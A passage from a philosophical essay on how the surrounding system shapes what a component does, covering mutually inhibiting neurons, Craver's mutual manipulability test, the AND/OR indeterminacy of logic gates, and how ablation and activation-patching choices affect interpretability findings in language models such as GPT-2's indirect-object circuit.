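B(t + 1) = A(t) AND NOT B(t)

A cell without rebound follows a different rule, which always gives 0. A cell alone is never inhibited, so the two rules give the same result at every step. When two rebounding cells are paired, and A starts out firing while B is silent, they fire alternately without end. If neither cell rebounds, both fall silent after the first step. If only B rebounds, it fires once and then both are silent.

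The rules are the same in the pair as they were alone, but D, the range of inputs over which we compare them, has changed. The cells changed it themselves, because each one's output is the other's input. The starting state matters too. If neither cell is firing initially, even a rebounding pair stays silent until something sets it off. Wang and Rinzel likewise found that a pair could settle into different stable patterns under the same settings.

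### What the rebound does depends on the connection

Wang and Rinzel also tried inhibition that faded slowly instead of instantly following the other cell's voltage. The two cells could then fire in sync. So rebound can explain why such a pair has a rhythm rather than staying silent, but an explanation of why the cells alternate rather than fire in sync must also include how fast the inhibition fades.

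Morozova and colleagues changed a different feature of the connection, the synaptic threshold, moving it from −54 to −28 millivolts in steps of 2. Low thresholds led to escape and high ones to release, with a mixture in between. Because the cells differed from one animal to another, the same threshold did not always produce the same mechanism. The experimenters therefore compared it with the pair's average voltage:

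quotient = (average voltage − synaptic threshold) / average voltage

If the average is −50 millivolts, a threshold of −54 millivolts gives a value of −0.08, and a threshold of −40 millivolts gives 0.2. Values below about −0.04 indicated escape, and values above about 0.1 indicated release.

They then varied the strength of the H current. In escape, a stronger H current sped up the rhythm because the inhibited cell reached the threshold sooner. In release, it slowed the rhythm because the active cell stayed active longer. With the threshold at an intermediate value of −40 millivolts, the H current had no effect on the rhythm's frequency. So the same change to the cells can speed up the rhythm, slow it or leave it unchanged, depending on the connection between them.

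For some settings, escape and release circuits did not differ significantly in most of the features that the experimenters measured, and they judged it practically impossible to identify the mechanism from undisturbed firing alone. But when they warmed the cells from 10 to 20 °C and kept the artificial currents independent of temperature, 9 of 15 release circuits lost their rhythm, while escape circuits kept a steady one as long as their two cells were similar.

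Claims about what a neuron does alone also need checking, because isolating it can alter it. *Bursting Dynamics Based on the Persistent Na+ and Na+/K+ Pump Currents* reports that isolated leech heartbeat neurons fire steadily when recorded with a sharp electrode inside the cell, but fire in bursts when recorded from outside. The sharp electrode lets current leak through the membrane, and adding two small artificial currents brought the bursts back. These neurons can therefore produce a rhythm alone, but mutual inhibition makes them alternate and, in models, lets them keep bursting over a much wider range of leak currents than a single cell can.

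### A dendrite that gets help from its neighbours

In the leech, the network strengthens something the component can already do. The starburst amacrine cell of the retina is similar. Its dendrites, the branches that receive signals, spread outwards from the cell body, and in this cell they also release transmitter. Each dendrite releases transmitter when an image moves outwards along it, but not when the image moves inwards.

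Part of the explanation lies inside the dendrite, which contains calcium channels that open at certain voltages. The rest lies in the network, in the position of the excitatory inputs along the dendrite and in inhibition from the dendrites of neighbouring starburst cells. Lee and Zhou (2006) found that this inhibition contributes to the preference for outward motion. But Hausselt and colleagues (2007) found that the preference survived when they blocked the receptors for inhibition with drugs. So the neighbours' inhibition can help to explain why the preference is as strong as it is rather than weaker, but not why there was any preference at all under the conditions of that experiment.

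The ganglion cells that receive signals from starburst cells depend more on the network. Some respond to motion in only one direction, and they appear to have no internal mechanism for this. Starburst dendrites that prefer the opposite direction suppress the ganglion cell's responses to motion in that direction. When Yoshida and colleagues (2001) removed the starburst cells, the ganglion cells lost their preference. They could still fire, but we cannot infer from this which direction they signal in the intact retina.

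### When a whole is just the sum of its parts

Wimsatt, who drew the earlier contrast between a sandpile and a clock, also explained more exactly when parts simply add up. He calls a property of a whole aggregative if it meets four conditions. The property stays the same when we swap the parts with one another or with others of the same kind. Adding or removing parts changes the amount of the property but not its kind. We can take the whole apart and put it back together in another way without affecting the property. The parts neither help nor hinder one another in producing it.

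The mass of a sandpile meets all four conditions, but the rhythm of a half-centre oscillator meets only the first, and only if its two cells are alike. Removing one cell ends the alternation rather than halving it. If we rebuild the pair so that each cell inhibits itself instead of its partner, the crude model above goes silent. The rhythm fails the last condition outright because it depends on each cell inhibiting the other.

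Thresholds violate the second condition. Three parts that each contribute 0.2 add up to 0.6, which is enough to turn on a part with a threshold of 0.5. Removing one lowers the sum to 0.4, so the output drops from 1 to 0 rather than by a third.

The term "aggregative" applies to a particular property of a system, not to the system as a whole. The mass of the two neurons is the sum of their separate masses, but their rhythm is not a sum of anything they do separately. When a property fails the conditions for being aggregative, we can conclude that arrangement or interaction matters, but not which parts are responsible.

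### Craver's test for parts of a mechanism

In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), the philosopher Carl Craver proposed a mutual manipulability test for whether a part is relevant to what the whole does. The test has two conditions. We must be able to change what the whole does by changing what the part does, and vice versa. Meeting both conditions is enough to show that the part is relevant, and meeting neither is enough to show that it is irrelevant.

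The requirement to intervene on the part rules out mere side effects. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, quote Craver's example of blood flow in the brain. Blood flow increases when people perform a mental task, but preventing the increase does not stop them, so Craver excludes it from the mechanism. The H current in the crab pair looks like part of the mechanism, because removing it disrupts the alternation, and starting the alternation makes each cell's H current rise and fall.

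Critics object to intervening on the whole. Craver wanted both manipulations to be ideal interventions in Woodward's sense, so a manipulation of the whole should affect the part only through the whole. But the whole cannot change unless some of its parts do. Anyone who makes the two neurons start alternating does so by changing one of them directly, rather than through the whole. If the whole is distinct from its parts and does not cause them to change, as Craver assumed, the intervention he asks for is impossible.

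Craver and colleagues replaced the test in 2021. They treat what the system does as a relation between a starting condition and a final one, and count a part as relevant if its activity lies causally between them. To show this, an experimenter starts the process while preventing the part's activity and checks whether the final condition changes. She also stimulates the part and checks whether the final condition occurs, and starts the process normally and checks whether the part becomes active. The activity has to be of the same kind, and in an overlapping range, in all three experiments. Passing these tests is sufficient for relevance but not necessary. For example, each of a person's two kidneys helps regulate the concentration of the blood, but removing one has no effect because the other compensates.

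Baumgartner and Casini think that this gives up what made the original distinctive. The new test finds ordinary causes between an input and an output, so it no longer describes a special, non-causal kind of explanation. It also can't identify which parts are irrelevant. They prefer their own theory, but both criticisms follow from the test as stated. The first does little to weaken the thesis about components, which requires only that a component's rule be causally relevant to what the system does, whether or not philosophers recognise a further relation between parts and wholes. The second is a practical limitation, because a component that fails the test may still matter.

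The 2021 test is also limited because it concerns a part's activity rather than its rule. Silencing or stimulating one of the crab neurons would show that its firing matters to the rhythm, but not that its rebound does. Showing that requires changing how the neuron responds to inhibition, as the experimenters did when they varied the H current. Baumgartner and Casini make a similar point about the whole system. Tapping a worm on its head changes the input to its movement, whereas changing the relation between input and movement requires something like rewiring its brain.

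Kaiser and Krickel argue in *Individuation of Cross-Cutting Causal Systems in Cognitive Science and Behavioral Ecology* that we must say what a system is responsible for before we can decide which parts belong to it. The memory system needs a beating heart, but the heart is not part of it, so strong causal dependence alone does not make something part of a system. On this view, the mechanism that explains why one dendrite of a starburst cell prefers outward motion can include the dendrites of neighbouring cells, even though they are not parts of that dendrite.

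### Whether the property was in the part all along

A critic may reply that in each of these cases the part already had the relevant property when it was alone. A neuron rebounds because of channels in its own membrane, and an experimenter who inhibited an isolated neuron and then stopped would have seen it fire. Likewise, 0.49 was already less than 0.51 before anyone connected a threshold.

The critic is right about this, and an experiment by Sorensen and colleagues supports the point directly. They paired a living leech heartbeat neuron with an electronic one, basing its internal currents on measurements at controlled voltages in living cells. Both neurons fired steadily until the experimenters switched on artificial inhibition between them, then immediately began to alternate. Measurements made outside the circuit had captured enough of the neuron's behaviour for the copy to work inside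 it. Wang and Rinzel's analysis also supports the critic, since they worked out what the pair would do from the properties of the cells and the connection. The rebound is therefore intrinsic to the neuron, and does nothing alone only in the sense that nothing triggers it. It is less clear that bench tests can always settle which rule a component follows when one can read the device as either an AND gate or an OR gate.

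But saying that a part has an intrinsic ability already assumes certain surroundings. Ylikoski points out in *Causal and constitutive explanation compared* that when we call a glass fragile and an iron bar not, we have in mind something like room temperature and a hammer blow. A cold enough iron bar would probably break too. Similarly, "this neuron rebounds" means that it fires after inhibition of a certain strength and duration.

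The experimenter still needs to know which conditions to try. Four trials are enough for an AND gate, but a part with thirty inputs that are each on or off has more than a billion possible combinations. If its output also depends on earlier inputs, as a rebounding neuron's does, she has to consider sequences of inputs as well. She can't test them all, but knowing about the system helps her choose. If she knows that another neuron inhibits this one for part of every cycle, she has a reason to test inhibition of about that strength and duration. If she knows that the next part has a threshold of 0.5, she has a reason to measure most carefully near 0.5. The part has its properties independently of the system, but she has to look at the system to learn which of them are worth testing.

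A rebounding neuron alone on a dish does have the ability to alternate with a similar neuron if fast inhibition connects them, so the critic could include the system in the description of the ability. But the neuron also has the ability to fire in time with a similar neuron if slow inhibition connects them, and countless other abilities of this sort. To pick out the one that explains an actual rhythm, we have to describe the actual connection. Ylikoski gives the example of an electric drill left inside a nuclear reactor. The drill has the ability to cause a major disaster, but taking it apart would be a foolish way to investigate that ability.

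## Whether the surrounding system settles which computation a component performs

Four bench tests show which voltage a two-input gate outputs for each pair of input voltages, but not whether it is an AND gate or an OR gate. Those names describe what happens to 0s and 1s, and someone has to decide which voltage counts as 0 and which as 1. Philosophers call this the indeterminacy of computation. They disagree about what removes it and whether it needs to be removed.

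### One gate with two readings

Suppose a gate's output is high (5 to 10 volts) when at least one input is high, and low (under 5 volts) when both inputs are low. Its behaviour can be written in 0s and 1s under two opposite conventions, with high as 1 and low as 0, or the reverse.

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | High counts as 1 | Low counts as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
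| low | high | high | 0, 1 gives 1 | 1, 0 gives 0 |
| high | low | high | 1, 0 gives 1 | 0, 1 gives 0 |
| high | high | high | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

If high counts as 1, the gate computes OR. If low counts as 1, it computes AND. The reason is a familiar law of logic:

NOT (NOT a OR NOT b) = a AND b

In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir connects such a gate to a robot arm with a pressure sensor on each side of its grasping surface. If pressure raises a sensor's voltage from low to high, and the arm moves when the gate's output is high, then pressure on either side moves the arm. If pressure instead lowers the voltage, and the arm moves when the output is low, then the arm moves only when there is pressure on both sides. According to Shagrir, OR explains the movement in the first arrangement and AND explains it in the second, although the gate is the same.

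Pressure can raise or lower each sensor's voltage, and the arm can respond to a high output or a low one, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible arrangements. Each gives a different rule relating pressure to movement. Besides OR and AND, the rules include NAND, NOR and four that treat the two sides differently, such as "move unless there is pressure on the left and none on the right". No such arrangement produces the other eight of the sixteen possible rules, such as XOR, which would move the arm when there is pressure on exactly one side. So the gate's voltage table excludes half of the rules, and the connections determine which of the others the arm follows.

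### Whether meaning or wiring selects the function

Shagrir uses his example to challenge the philosopher Frances Egan. In *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025), she holds that a computational theory specifies the mathematical function a system computes, but not what the system's states represent in the world, such as pressure on the left. She takes the computational structure to be real and calls what the states represent a gloss. Shagrir replies that the two are harder to separate than her view implies. Because the gate is the same in both arrangements, something outside it must make OR explanatory in one and AND in the other. He proposes that what the voltages represent makes this difference, since high voltage represents pressure in the first arrangement and low voltage represents it in the second. If he is right and representation is a gloss, then which function the gate computes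 is partly a gloss too.

Egan answers in *Author’s Reply to Oron Shagrir* that the gate's response to each input voltage is an internal fact, determined by its causal organisation. She agrees that facts outside the gate matter, but says they are causal facts about voltages, not facts about what represents what. She thinks that once we have described how the gate behaves at every voltage, we don't need meaning to determine which computation it performs.

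Egan traces the difference between the arrangements to the gate's responses to different input voltages, high in one and low in the other, but this can't be quite right. With pressure on one side only, the gate receives one high and one low input in both arrangements and gives a high output in both, yet the arm moves only in the first. The arrangements differ in how pressure affects the sensors' voltages and how the gate's output affects the arm. These are also causal facts, so Egan's main point stands. Rewiring the sensors changes when the arm moves, whereas merely starting to treat low voltage as standing for pressure, with the wiring unchanged, would not.

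Shagrir could respond that he claimed only that what the voltages represent determines which function the gate computes, not that it moves the arm. But in his example, the natural reason to say that high voltage represents pressure is that pressure makes the voltage high. What the voltages represent changes only when the wiring does, so the example can't show whether the representation or the wiring determines the function.

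Other philosophers deny that there is anything to select. Joe Dewhurst holds that the physical structure of a computing mechanism fully captures what it computes. Fresco and Miłkowski (2019) report in *Mechanistic Computational Individuation without Biting the Bullet* that he rejects any appeal to meaning to settle what a mechanism computes. Klein's forthcoming paper on the subject is subtitled *Isomorphism, Not Indeterminacy*. Exchanging 0 and 1 throughout the table for AND turns it into the table for OR, so the two tables share one structure. Shagrir objects that anyone who holds this view must drop mathematical content from computational theories. That is a problem for Egan, who needs such content in those theories, but Dewhurst and Klein can accept its removal.

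Harbecke and Shagrir (2019) raise another difficulty for Dewhurst's version in *The Role of the Environment in Computational Explanations*. If every physical difference between two devices made their computations different, hardly any two devices would compute the same thing, and scientists don't classify devices that way. Dimitri Coelho Mollo avoids much of this problem by grouping the voltages that a device treats alike, so that two gates with slightly different voltage ranges can still perform the same computation.

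Denying that the gate itself computes AND or OR takes little away from an explanation of what the arm does, because the voltage table and the wiring together determine when the arm moves. "AND" is a convenient description of the gate and its connections as a whole, and is misleading only when applied to the gate alone.

### How much of the surroundings counts

Gualtiero Piccinini accepts that facts outside a component help to determine what it computes, but he thinks nearby facts are enough. For a computer, these are the relations between its input devices and the signals they send, and between its outputs and the output devices. For a nervous system, they extend only to the sensory receptors and muscle fibres. He draws a comparison with plants. A plant absorbs many kinds of radiation, but only certain frequencies striking certain molecules lead to photosynthesis. A biologist who didn't know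 what acts on the plant and what follows would struggle to tell which of its internal events matter. Piccinini's proposal handles Shagrir's two arrangements easily, because the sensors and the arm are right next to the gate.

*Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation* (Fresco, Artiga and Wolf 2024) discusses a harder case, a circuit with three voltage ranges: low (1–2 volts), medium (3–4) and high (5–6). Its output is low when both inputs are low, high when both are high, and medium for the other seven combinations. If we group medium with high, the circuit computes OR, but if we group medium with low, it computes AND. Low counts as 0 in both cases, so this is a different problem from exchanging 0 and 1. Piccinini regards that exchange as mere relabelling and thinks the difficulty is how to group the physical states.

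Connecting the circuit to an arm doesn't settle which function it computes. The arm swings by less than 45 degrees, between 45 and 90, or more than 90, depending on the output voltage, and it moves the same way however we group the voltages. Piccinini answers that a system usually performs its "maximal task", the one that uses all its distinct states, so the circuit computes a function with three values. Fresco and colleagues doubt that this holds generally. A computer's arithmetic unit has more inputs than any one of its operations needs, and an evolved organism may not use everything its parts can do.

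Harbecke and Shagrir argue that even for a person, what he hears and does can fail to settle which computation he performs. Their example is an aircraft marshaller, who guides pilots with arm signals. He hears beeps in his earphones, and raises one arm for a beep on one side and both arms for beeps on both sides. At a commercial airport, pilots move forward only when both his arms are up. On an aircraft carrier, a single raised arm means that a wheel is not properly out, so a helicopter pilot climbs away if either arm is up. They conclude that the marshaller computes AND at the airport and OR on the carrier, even though he hears the same beeps and makes the same movements.

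But we can describe him as doing the same thing in both places. If L and R are each 1 when there is a beep on that side and 0 otherwise, he raises L + R arms, and

the pilot responds when L + R ≥ θ

where θ is 2 at the airport and 1 on the carrier. The marshaller adds, and the pilots supply the threshold. This accounts for everything the pilots do, so the example shows that AND and OR depend on the wider setting only if we have already assumed that the marshaller himself must be computing one of them. As with the outputs of 0.49 and 0.51, the next part of the system determines which differences matter.

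Harbecke and Shagrir's other main example is weaker. They imagine transplanting a retina into a heat detector, where it receives the same light and gives off the same electrical signals and heat as before. They say it now transmits heat much as a pipe transmits water, and computes nothing. But the detector uses the retina's heat and not its electrical signals, which is a causal fact about nearby connections.

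Fresco and colleagues instead use function and environment to settle which computation a system performs. They imagine a plankton with two light receptors that, like the circuit, behaves in three ways. It drifts when neither receptor detects light, swims upwards when both detect bright light, and otherwise moves sideways. When it is searching for food near the surface, only swimming up helps, so its visual system computes AND. When it needs to get away from competitors, moving up or sideways will do, so the same system computes OR. Their rule is to look inside a system first, then at its immediate surroundings, and to consider its wider role only if the computation is still unsettled.

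They also consider whether another part of the plankton settles which computation the visual system performs. A later part might respond only to the signal for upward movement, or to the signals for both upward and sideways movement. If so, there is no need to look outside the animal. If one later part uses the AND grouping and another uses the OR grouping, the visual system has both functions.

This view has some odd consequences, which Fresco and colleagues accept. Suppose some of the plankton migrate to a place where the later part still benefits them but no longer responds to the visual system's output. The visual system then stops computing, although it hasn't changed physically. Or suppose an exact copy of a later part appears by chance and starts using the OR grouping. The visual system still doesn't have the function of computing OR, because natural selection never favoured that use.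 But replacing the visual system's rule would have the same immediate effect on the plankton's movements whether the later part evolved or appeared yesterday. History can determine what a component is for, but that is a separate question from what its rule contributes to present behaviour.

Harbecke and Shagrir conclude from examples like these that context helps determine what a system computes, and that a complete computational explanation need not describe the mechanism linking the system to that context. If the marshaller worked from the control tower, directing a robot with buttons while colleagues whispered "beep" in his ears, he would perform the same computation through a very different mechanism.

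David Marr and Ellen Hildreth's 1980 theory of vision is a real case. It holds that early vision computes where the second derivative of light intensity crosses zero, which is where the intensity changes most sharply. This finds the edges of objects because, in our world, sharp changes in intensity tend to come from the boundaries of surfaces or of light and shade. The explanation relies on this fact about the world but doesn't describe how the light reached the eye. It would still hold if a camera and a screen came between a butterfly and the retina. Harbecke and Shagrir explain the computation's success by a mathematical similarity between what the visual system computes and how light varies at edges.

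Their conclusion about mechanisms seems right for the robot arm as well. We need to know whether pressure raises or lowers the voltage, but not whether a spring or a strain gauge does it. The voltage still depends causally on the pressure, though. Similarly, if intensity in the image no longer depended on the surfaces in front of the eye, computing the same derivative would not find their edges. We can leave out how the world affects the input, but not that the input depends on the world in a particular way.

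### What the label "negation neuron" claims

When researchers call part of a network a "negation neuron", the label can cover several claims, and the neuron alone supports only some of them. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives a way to separate them. She divides a model into an upstream part, which turns each input into a component's activity, and a downstream part, which turns that activity into the model's output. She then sets out three conditions for saying that the activity represents a property of the input:

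- Information: the activity carries information about the property.
- Use: the model uses that information to perform the task.
- Misrepresentation: the activity could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

Philosophers of cognitive science widely accept conditions like these, and Harding treats them as building blocks for a theory of representation rather than a strict definition. On the bench, the gate's output carries information about its input voltages, but none about pressure until someone connects the sensors. Nothing uses the output until someone connects the arm. A faulty sensor can cause an error only once the arm is connected, by making it move as if something had touched it.

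A neuron's weights fix how it responds to any given vector and what it adds to the residual stream. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) describes one neuron in these terms. In this type of MLP layer, a neuron's activation is a product of two numbers:

activation = σ(g · x) × (u · x)

contribution = activation × v

Here x is the incoming vector, g and u are the neuron's input weights, v is its output weights and σ is a non-linear function. For this neuron, g and u both pick out a direction associated with the words "negative" and "positive". A positive activation promotes those words, minus signs and the closing brackets of computer code. The highest activations, up to +2.76, came from code with comparison and negation operators and from formal text about positive and negative quantities. But text about time produced negative activations as strong as −4.53. So a label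 like "polarity neuron" describes only the neuron's positive activations and leaves out its strongest activations, which are negative.

As with the gate, part of how we describe the neuron is a convention. If we reverse the signs of both u and v, every activation changes sign but the contribution stays the same, because the two minus signs cancel. The change therefore makes no difference to any later part of the model. We could let negative rather than positive activations stand for polarity, but what the neuron adds in response to each incoming vector does not depend on that choice.

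An MLP neuron reads only one position, so at the word "good" it can't tell "good" from "not good" unless an earlier attention head has brought in information about the "not". *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) reports that attention in the early and middle layers moves this information to the position of the negated word. If the attention heads before it were different, a neuron with the same weights might carry no information about negation.

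Information is the easiest condition to test, because it requires only recording the activity and checking what it predicts. In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier to predict properties such as a word's part of speech from the activations of translation and language models. They then ranked neurons by the weight the classifier gave them. For English parts of speech, the classifier was right for 93.5% of words when it used the translation model's activations. Guessing each word's most common part of speech was already right for 91.6%, so it is important to compare the classifier's accuracy with that of a simple guess.

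Dalvi and colleagues also set neurons to zero, both in the classifier and in the original model. If the classifier gets worse without certain neurons, those neurons carried information that the classifier used. Only zeroing neurons in the original model gives evidence about what the model itself uses, and the researchers measured the effect on translation quality or on how well the model predicted text. A drop in either of these broad measures shows that the neurons matter to the model, but not that the model used them to identify parts of speech.

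Another early study, *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018), examined a network that classified the sentiment of sentences. It found three filters, a type of hidden unit, that contributed strongly to the network's response to "not good" in "this is not good". The filters responded largely to negation, but also to some diminishing phrases and a few apparently unrelated ones, so "negation" is only an approximate description of what they responded to. This method is closer to a test of use, because the search began with what contributed to the network's output.

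The strongest evidence that models use these neurons comes from changing them and measuring the effect on answers that depend on negation. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) selected 256 neurons from 353,280 and restored their activity. This raised the log-probability of the original answer by 4.05 nats, equivalent to making it about 57 times as probable, and lowered that of the alternative by 2.47 nats. The gap between the two answers shifted by 24.7% on a normalised measure, compared with 0.1% for matched random neurons. Another test set the selected heads and neurons to the values they normally take when the prompt contains a negation. In every model tested, this reduced matches with the original answer more than doing the same to random components.

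These results support calling the 256 neurons negation-specific as a group, but not individually. The selected neurons also overlapped only partly between relations, the kinds of fact a prompt might ask about. A neuron that helps with negation for one relation may contribute little for another, so anyone using the label should specify which inputs it covers.

Misrepresentation requires a standard of correctness as well as a downstream system. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with their circuit of XNOR gates, in which one variable stands for whether two faces have the same expression. If both faces are smiling and an experimenter sets the variable to 0, the circuit treats them as different, so its output is wrong. But suppose a trained network does almost what the circuit does, and gets one pair of faces wrong. We could describe it by a slightly more complicated rule that includes this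 exception, and then the network would follow its rule perfectly and there would be no error to explain. To speak of misrepresentation, we have to prefer the simpler rule even though it fits the network less well. Geiger and colleagues suggest we might do so because the larger system may treat the response as an error and tend to correct it, or because simpler rules may be better for prediction.

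The same choice arises for a neuron that responds both to ordinary negation and to "not only". If later layers then treat "not only cheap but good" as a denial that something is cheap, we can say that the neuron misrepresented the sentence. We can also say that the neuron detects any use of "not", so its response was correct and the later layers made the mistake. Neither the neuron's weights nor the wiring around it settles which description to prefer. Harding takes the standard from the task, which includes a measure of output quality. An activation is incorrect when it leads the downstream system to treat an input as having a property it lacks, and this usually makes the output worse by that measure. Responding to "not only" as if it were "not" would be an error if the task is to judge whether something is cheap, but correct if the task is only to detect the word "not".

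## How ablation and patching experiments choose the contrast

Anyone who runs an ablation or patching experiment specifies every term in "c rather than c* causes e rather than e*", even if they don't think of it that way. The replacement value is c*, the measure determines e*, and the prompts set the conditions.

Choosing a replacement value amounts to choosing a rival rule. If f(x) is the component's output when the model runs on prompt x, the common choices are

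zero ablation: f′(x) = 0

mean ablation: f′(x) = the average of f over some reference prompts

patching from a paired prompt: f′(x) = f(x′), where x′ is the partner of x

In resampling, x′ is a prompt drawn at random instead of a fixed partner.

### A sentence with two names

The best-known example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied a task in GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads. The model reads an unfinished sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. It gave the right name a higher score than the repeated name in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences.

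Wang and colleagues explained this behaviour with a circuit of 26 heads. In outline, it works in three steps:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads and induction heads signal that the name has occurred before, and where.
2. Inhibition heads carry this signal to the end of the sentence, where it reduces the attention that later heads give to "John".
3. Name-mover heads copy the name that they still attend to, "Mary", and so raise its score.

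### The alternative cause

We can split a head's output on a prompt into its average and its deviation from that average, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) does:

f(x) = μ + δ(x)

Zero ablation removes a component's whole output, while mean ablation removes only δ(x), the output's deviation from its average. Suppose a head adds 5 to the score of the right answer on average, and 5.2 on one particular prompt. On that prompt, zero ablation lowers the score by 5.2 and mean ablation by 0.2. The drop of 5.2 shows that the score depends on the head contributing roughly its usual amount. It doesn't show that the score depends on how the head's output varies between prompts, which is usually what claims about a head's function are about.

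*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on a head's average output as a constant. But in preliminary experiments for *Thinking Sparks!*, which examined heads in reasoning models, mean ablation often barely distinguished one group of heads from another. The researchers used zero ablation instead, and took a large effect as evidence only that the model needs the heads when the alternative is to remove them completely.

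The reference prompts also affect what mean ablation removes. Every sentence in the two-name task repeats a name, so a head's average over those sentences would still contain the information that some name occurs twice. Wang and colleagues therefore removed this information by averaging over sentences with three different names, such as "Alice and Bob … Carol". They averaged separately within each sentence template to keep the grammatical information.

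An experimenter can also change a different cause from the one she intended. In a transformer, an attention block joins its heads' outputs and multiplies the result by a matrix, which mixes them. Zeroing one head's share of the numbers before this multiplication removes that head's contribution, but zeroing the same positions afterwards removes part of every head's contribution. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared the two methods on a copying task and found almost no correlation between their effects (r = 0.057). None of the five heads with the largest effects under one method was in the top five under the other.

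### The alternative effect

Wang and colleagues measured the model's success in two ways. One was the probability of the right name, which averaged 49%. The other was the difference between two scores, or logits, which averaged 3.56:

gap = score(Mary) − score(John) = log [P(Mary) / P(John)]

A gap of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". We can use the gap to study why the model answers "Mary" rather than "John", and the probability of "Mary" to study why it answers "Mary" rather than anything else. If a head adds 1 to the score of every name, the gap stays the same but the probability of "Mary" goes up. That head helps explain why the model gives a name rather than a word like "the", but not why it chooses "Mary" over other names.

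Probability can also hide an effect because it can't fall below zero. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, changed the second "John" in the sentence to "Mary", so that the model expected "John" next. They then inserted each head's output from the original sentence and looked for heads whose effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. One head in the circuit normally lowers the score of the right name. But "Mary" had a probability of only 0.03 in the altered sentence, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03, and an effect had to reach −0.027 to count. This head's effect was −0.022, so they missed it when they measured probability but found it when they measured the score gap, which has no such floor.

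The gap has its own weakness. It can improve because the model has become worse at giving the wrong answer, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Suppose the gap is 3 on the original prompt and −3 on the altered one, and a patch damages the model so badly that it gives both names the same score. The gap is now 0, halfway between −3 and 3, so the patch appears to have restored half of the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking each name's score separately.

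Accuracy is coarser than either measure because it records only whether the top answer is right. When a model is nearly always right, ablating a head may make the model much less confident without changing its answer, and a researcher who measures only accuracy will then find no effect.

### What changing only the names tests

In an appendix, Wang and colleagues show how much the result depends on the paired prompt. They took the combined output of four inhibition heads from an altered sentence, inserted it into the run on the original sentence, and let the rest of the model continue. The altered sentences differed in which name occurred twice and in whether that name first appeared in the first or second position. The examples here use an original sentence with the pattern "Mary and John … John".

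| Repeated name | Position of its first occurrence | Example | Gap after patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| same | same | Mary and John … John | 3.55 |
| random | same | Alice and Bob … Bob | 2.45 |
| the other name | same | John and Mary … Mary | 1.77 |
| same | switched | John and Mary … John | −0.99 |
| random | switched | Bob and Alice … Bob | −1.96 |
| the other name | switched | Mary and John … Mary | −3.16 |

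Replacing the names with random ones lowers the gap by 1.10, which shows that the inhibition heads partly pass on the identity of the repeated name. Switching the position while keeping the names lowers the gap by 4.54, about four times as much, and makes the model prefer "John". A researcher who changed only the names would find that these heads matter but miss most of their contribution, because the position is the same in both sentences.

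The two effects roughly add up. Let p be 1 if the position is the same and −1 if it is switched, and let t be 1 for the same name, 0 for a random one and −1 for the other name. Then

gap ≈ 2.31p + 0.99t

with an average error of 7% of the normal gap.

Changing only the names is even more misleading for the duplicate-token and induction heads, because it makes them look almost irrelevant. Wang and colleagues patched these heads and compared the fall in the gap with the fall from patching the inhibition heads. It was at least 88% as large when they patched from sentences with an altered position, but less than 8% as large when they changed the repeated name and kept its position.

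All six sentences repeat a name, so comparing them can't reveal a component that detects only whether any name occurs twice. The next word should also be a name in all six, as it should in the three-name sentences that Wang and colleagues used for mean ablation. Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point with prompts about which country Angela Merkel and Joe Biden lead. Patching between these prompts can find components that respond to the difference between the two politicians, but not components that prepare the model to name a country.

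The same choice of contrast arises in multiple-choice questions, where a model has to pick an answer and then give the letter next to it. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) uses two kinds of altered prompt. One changes the correct letter, and patching with it helps explain why the model answered "A" rather than "B". The other changes the correct content, and patching with it helps explain why the model chose that content rather than another option's.

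The prompts also limit the conditions to which a result applies. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that mentioned Mary again, such as "Mary had a good day." The gap fell to 1.23, and the model preferred "John" 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the model preferred "John" only 0.4% of the time, so the added length did not cause the change. With the extra "Mary", the inhibition heads attended to both repeated names. This never happens in the sentences Wang and colleagues used to find the circuit, and their account of the circuit does not cover it.

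### How far the results shift

Zhang and Nanda made the first systematic comparison of these choices in 2023. Two common ways to alter a prompt were to add random noise to the vectors for its key words and to swap in similar words, such as "Colosseum" for "Eiffel Tower". Earlier work with noise had traced factual recall to the early-middle MLP layers of GPT-2 XL. Using 145 pairs of prompts, Zhang and Nanda found a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but nothing comparable with swapped words. Depending on the settings, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped words.

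Swapping the landmark sets up a contrast with a definite alternative answer, "Rome" rather than "Paris", but adding noise does not. Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise puts the model into states it never reaches in normal operation. In the two-name task, the name movers normally gave the right name an average attention of 0.58, but with noise they split their attention between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the inhibition heads' outputs brought back the whole score gap after a word swap, but only about half of it after noise. Zhang and Nanda did not conclude that results obtained with noise are illusory, and in some arithmetic tasks the word swap gave the sharper peak.

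The results also depended on which word they altered. They missed most of the three name movers when they altered the second "John", but found all three with almost every technique when they altered the first mention of each name.

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) examined a task in which a model completes a span of years with a later year. Changing both the replacement value and the method of combining results across prompts produced a very different circuit from the usual one. Only 8.6% of the connections in either circuit appeared in both. Because the two settings changed together, we can't tell how much of the difference was due to the replacement value.

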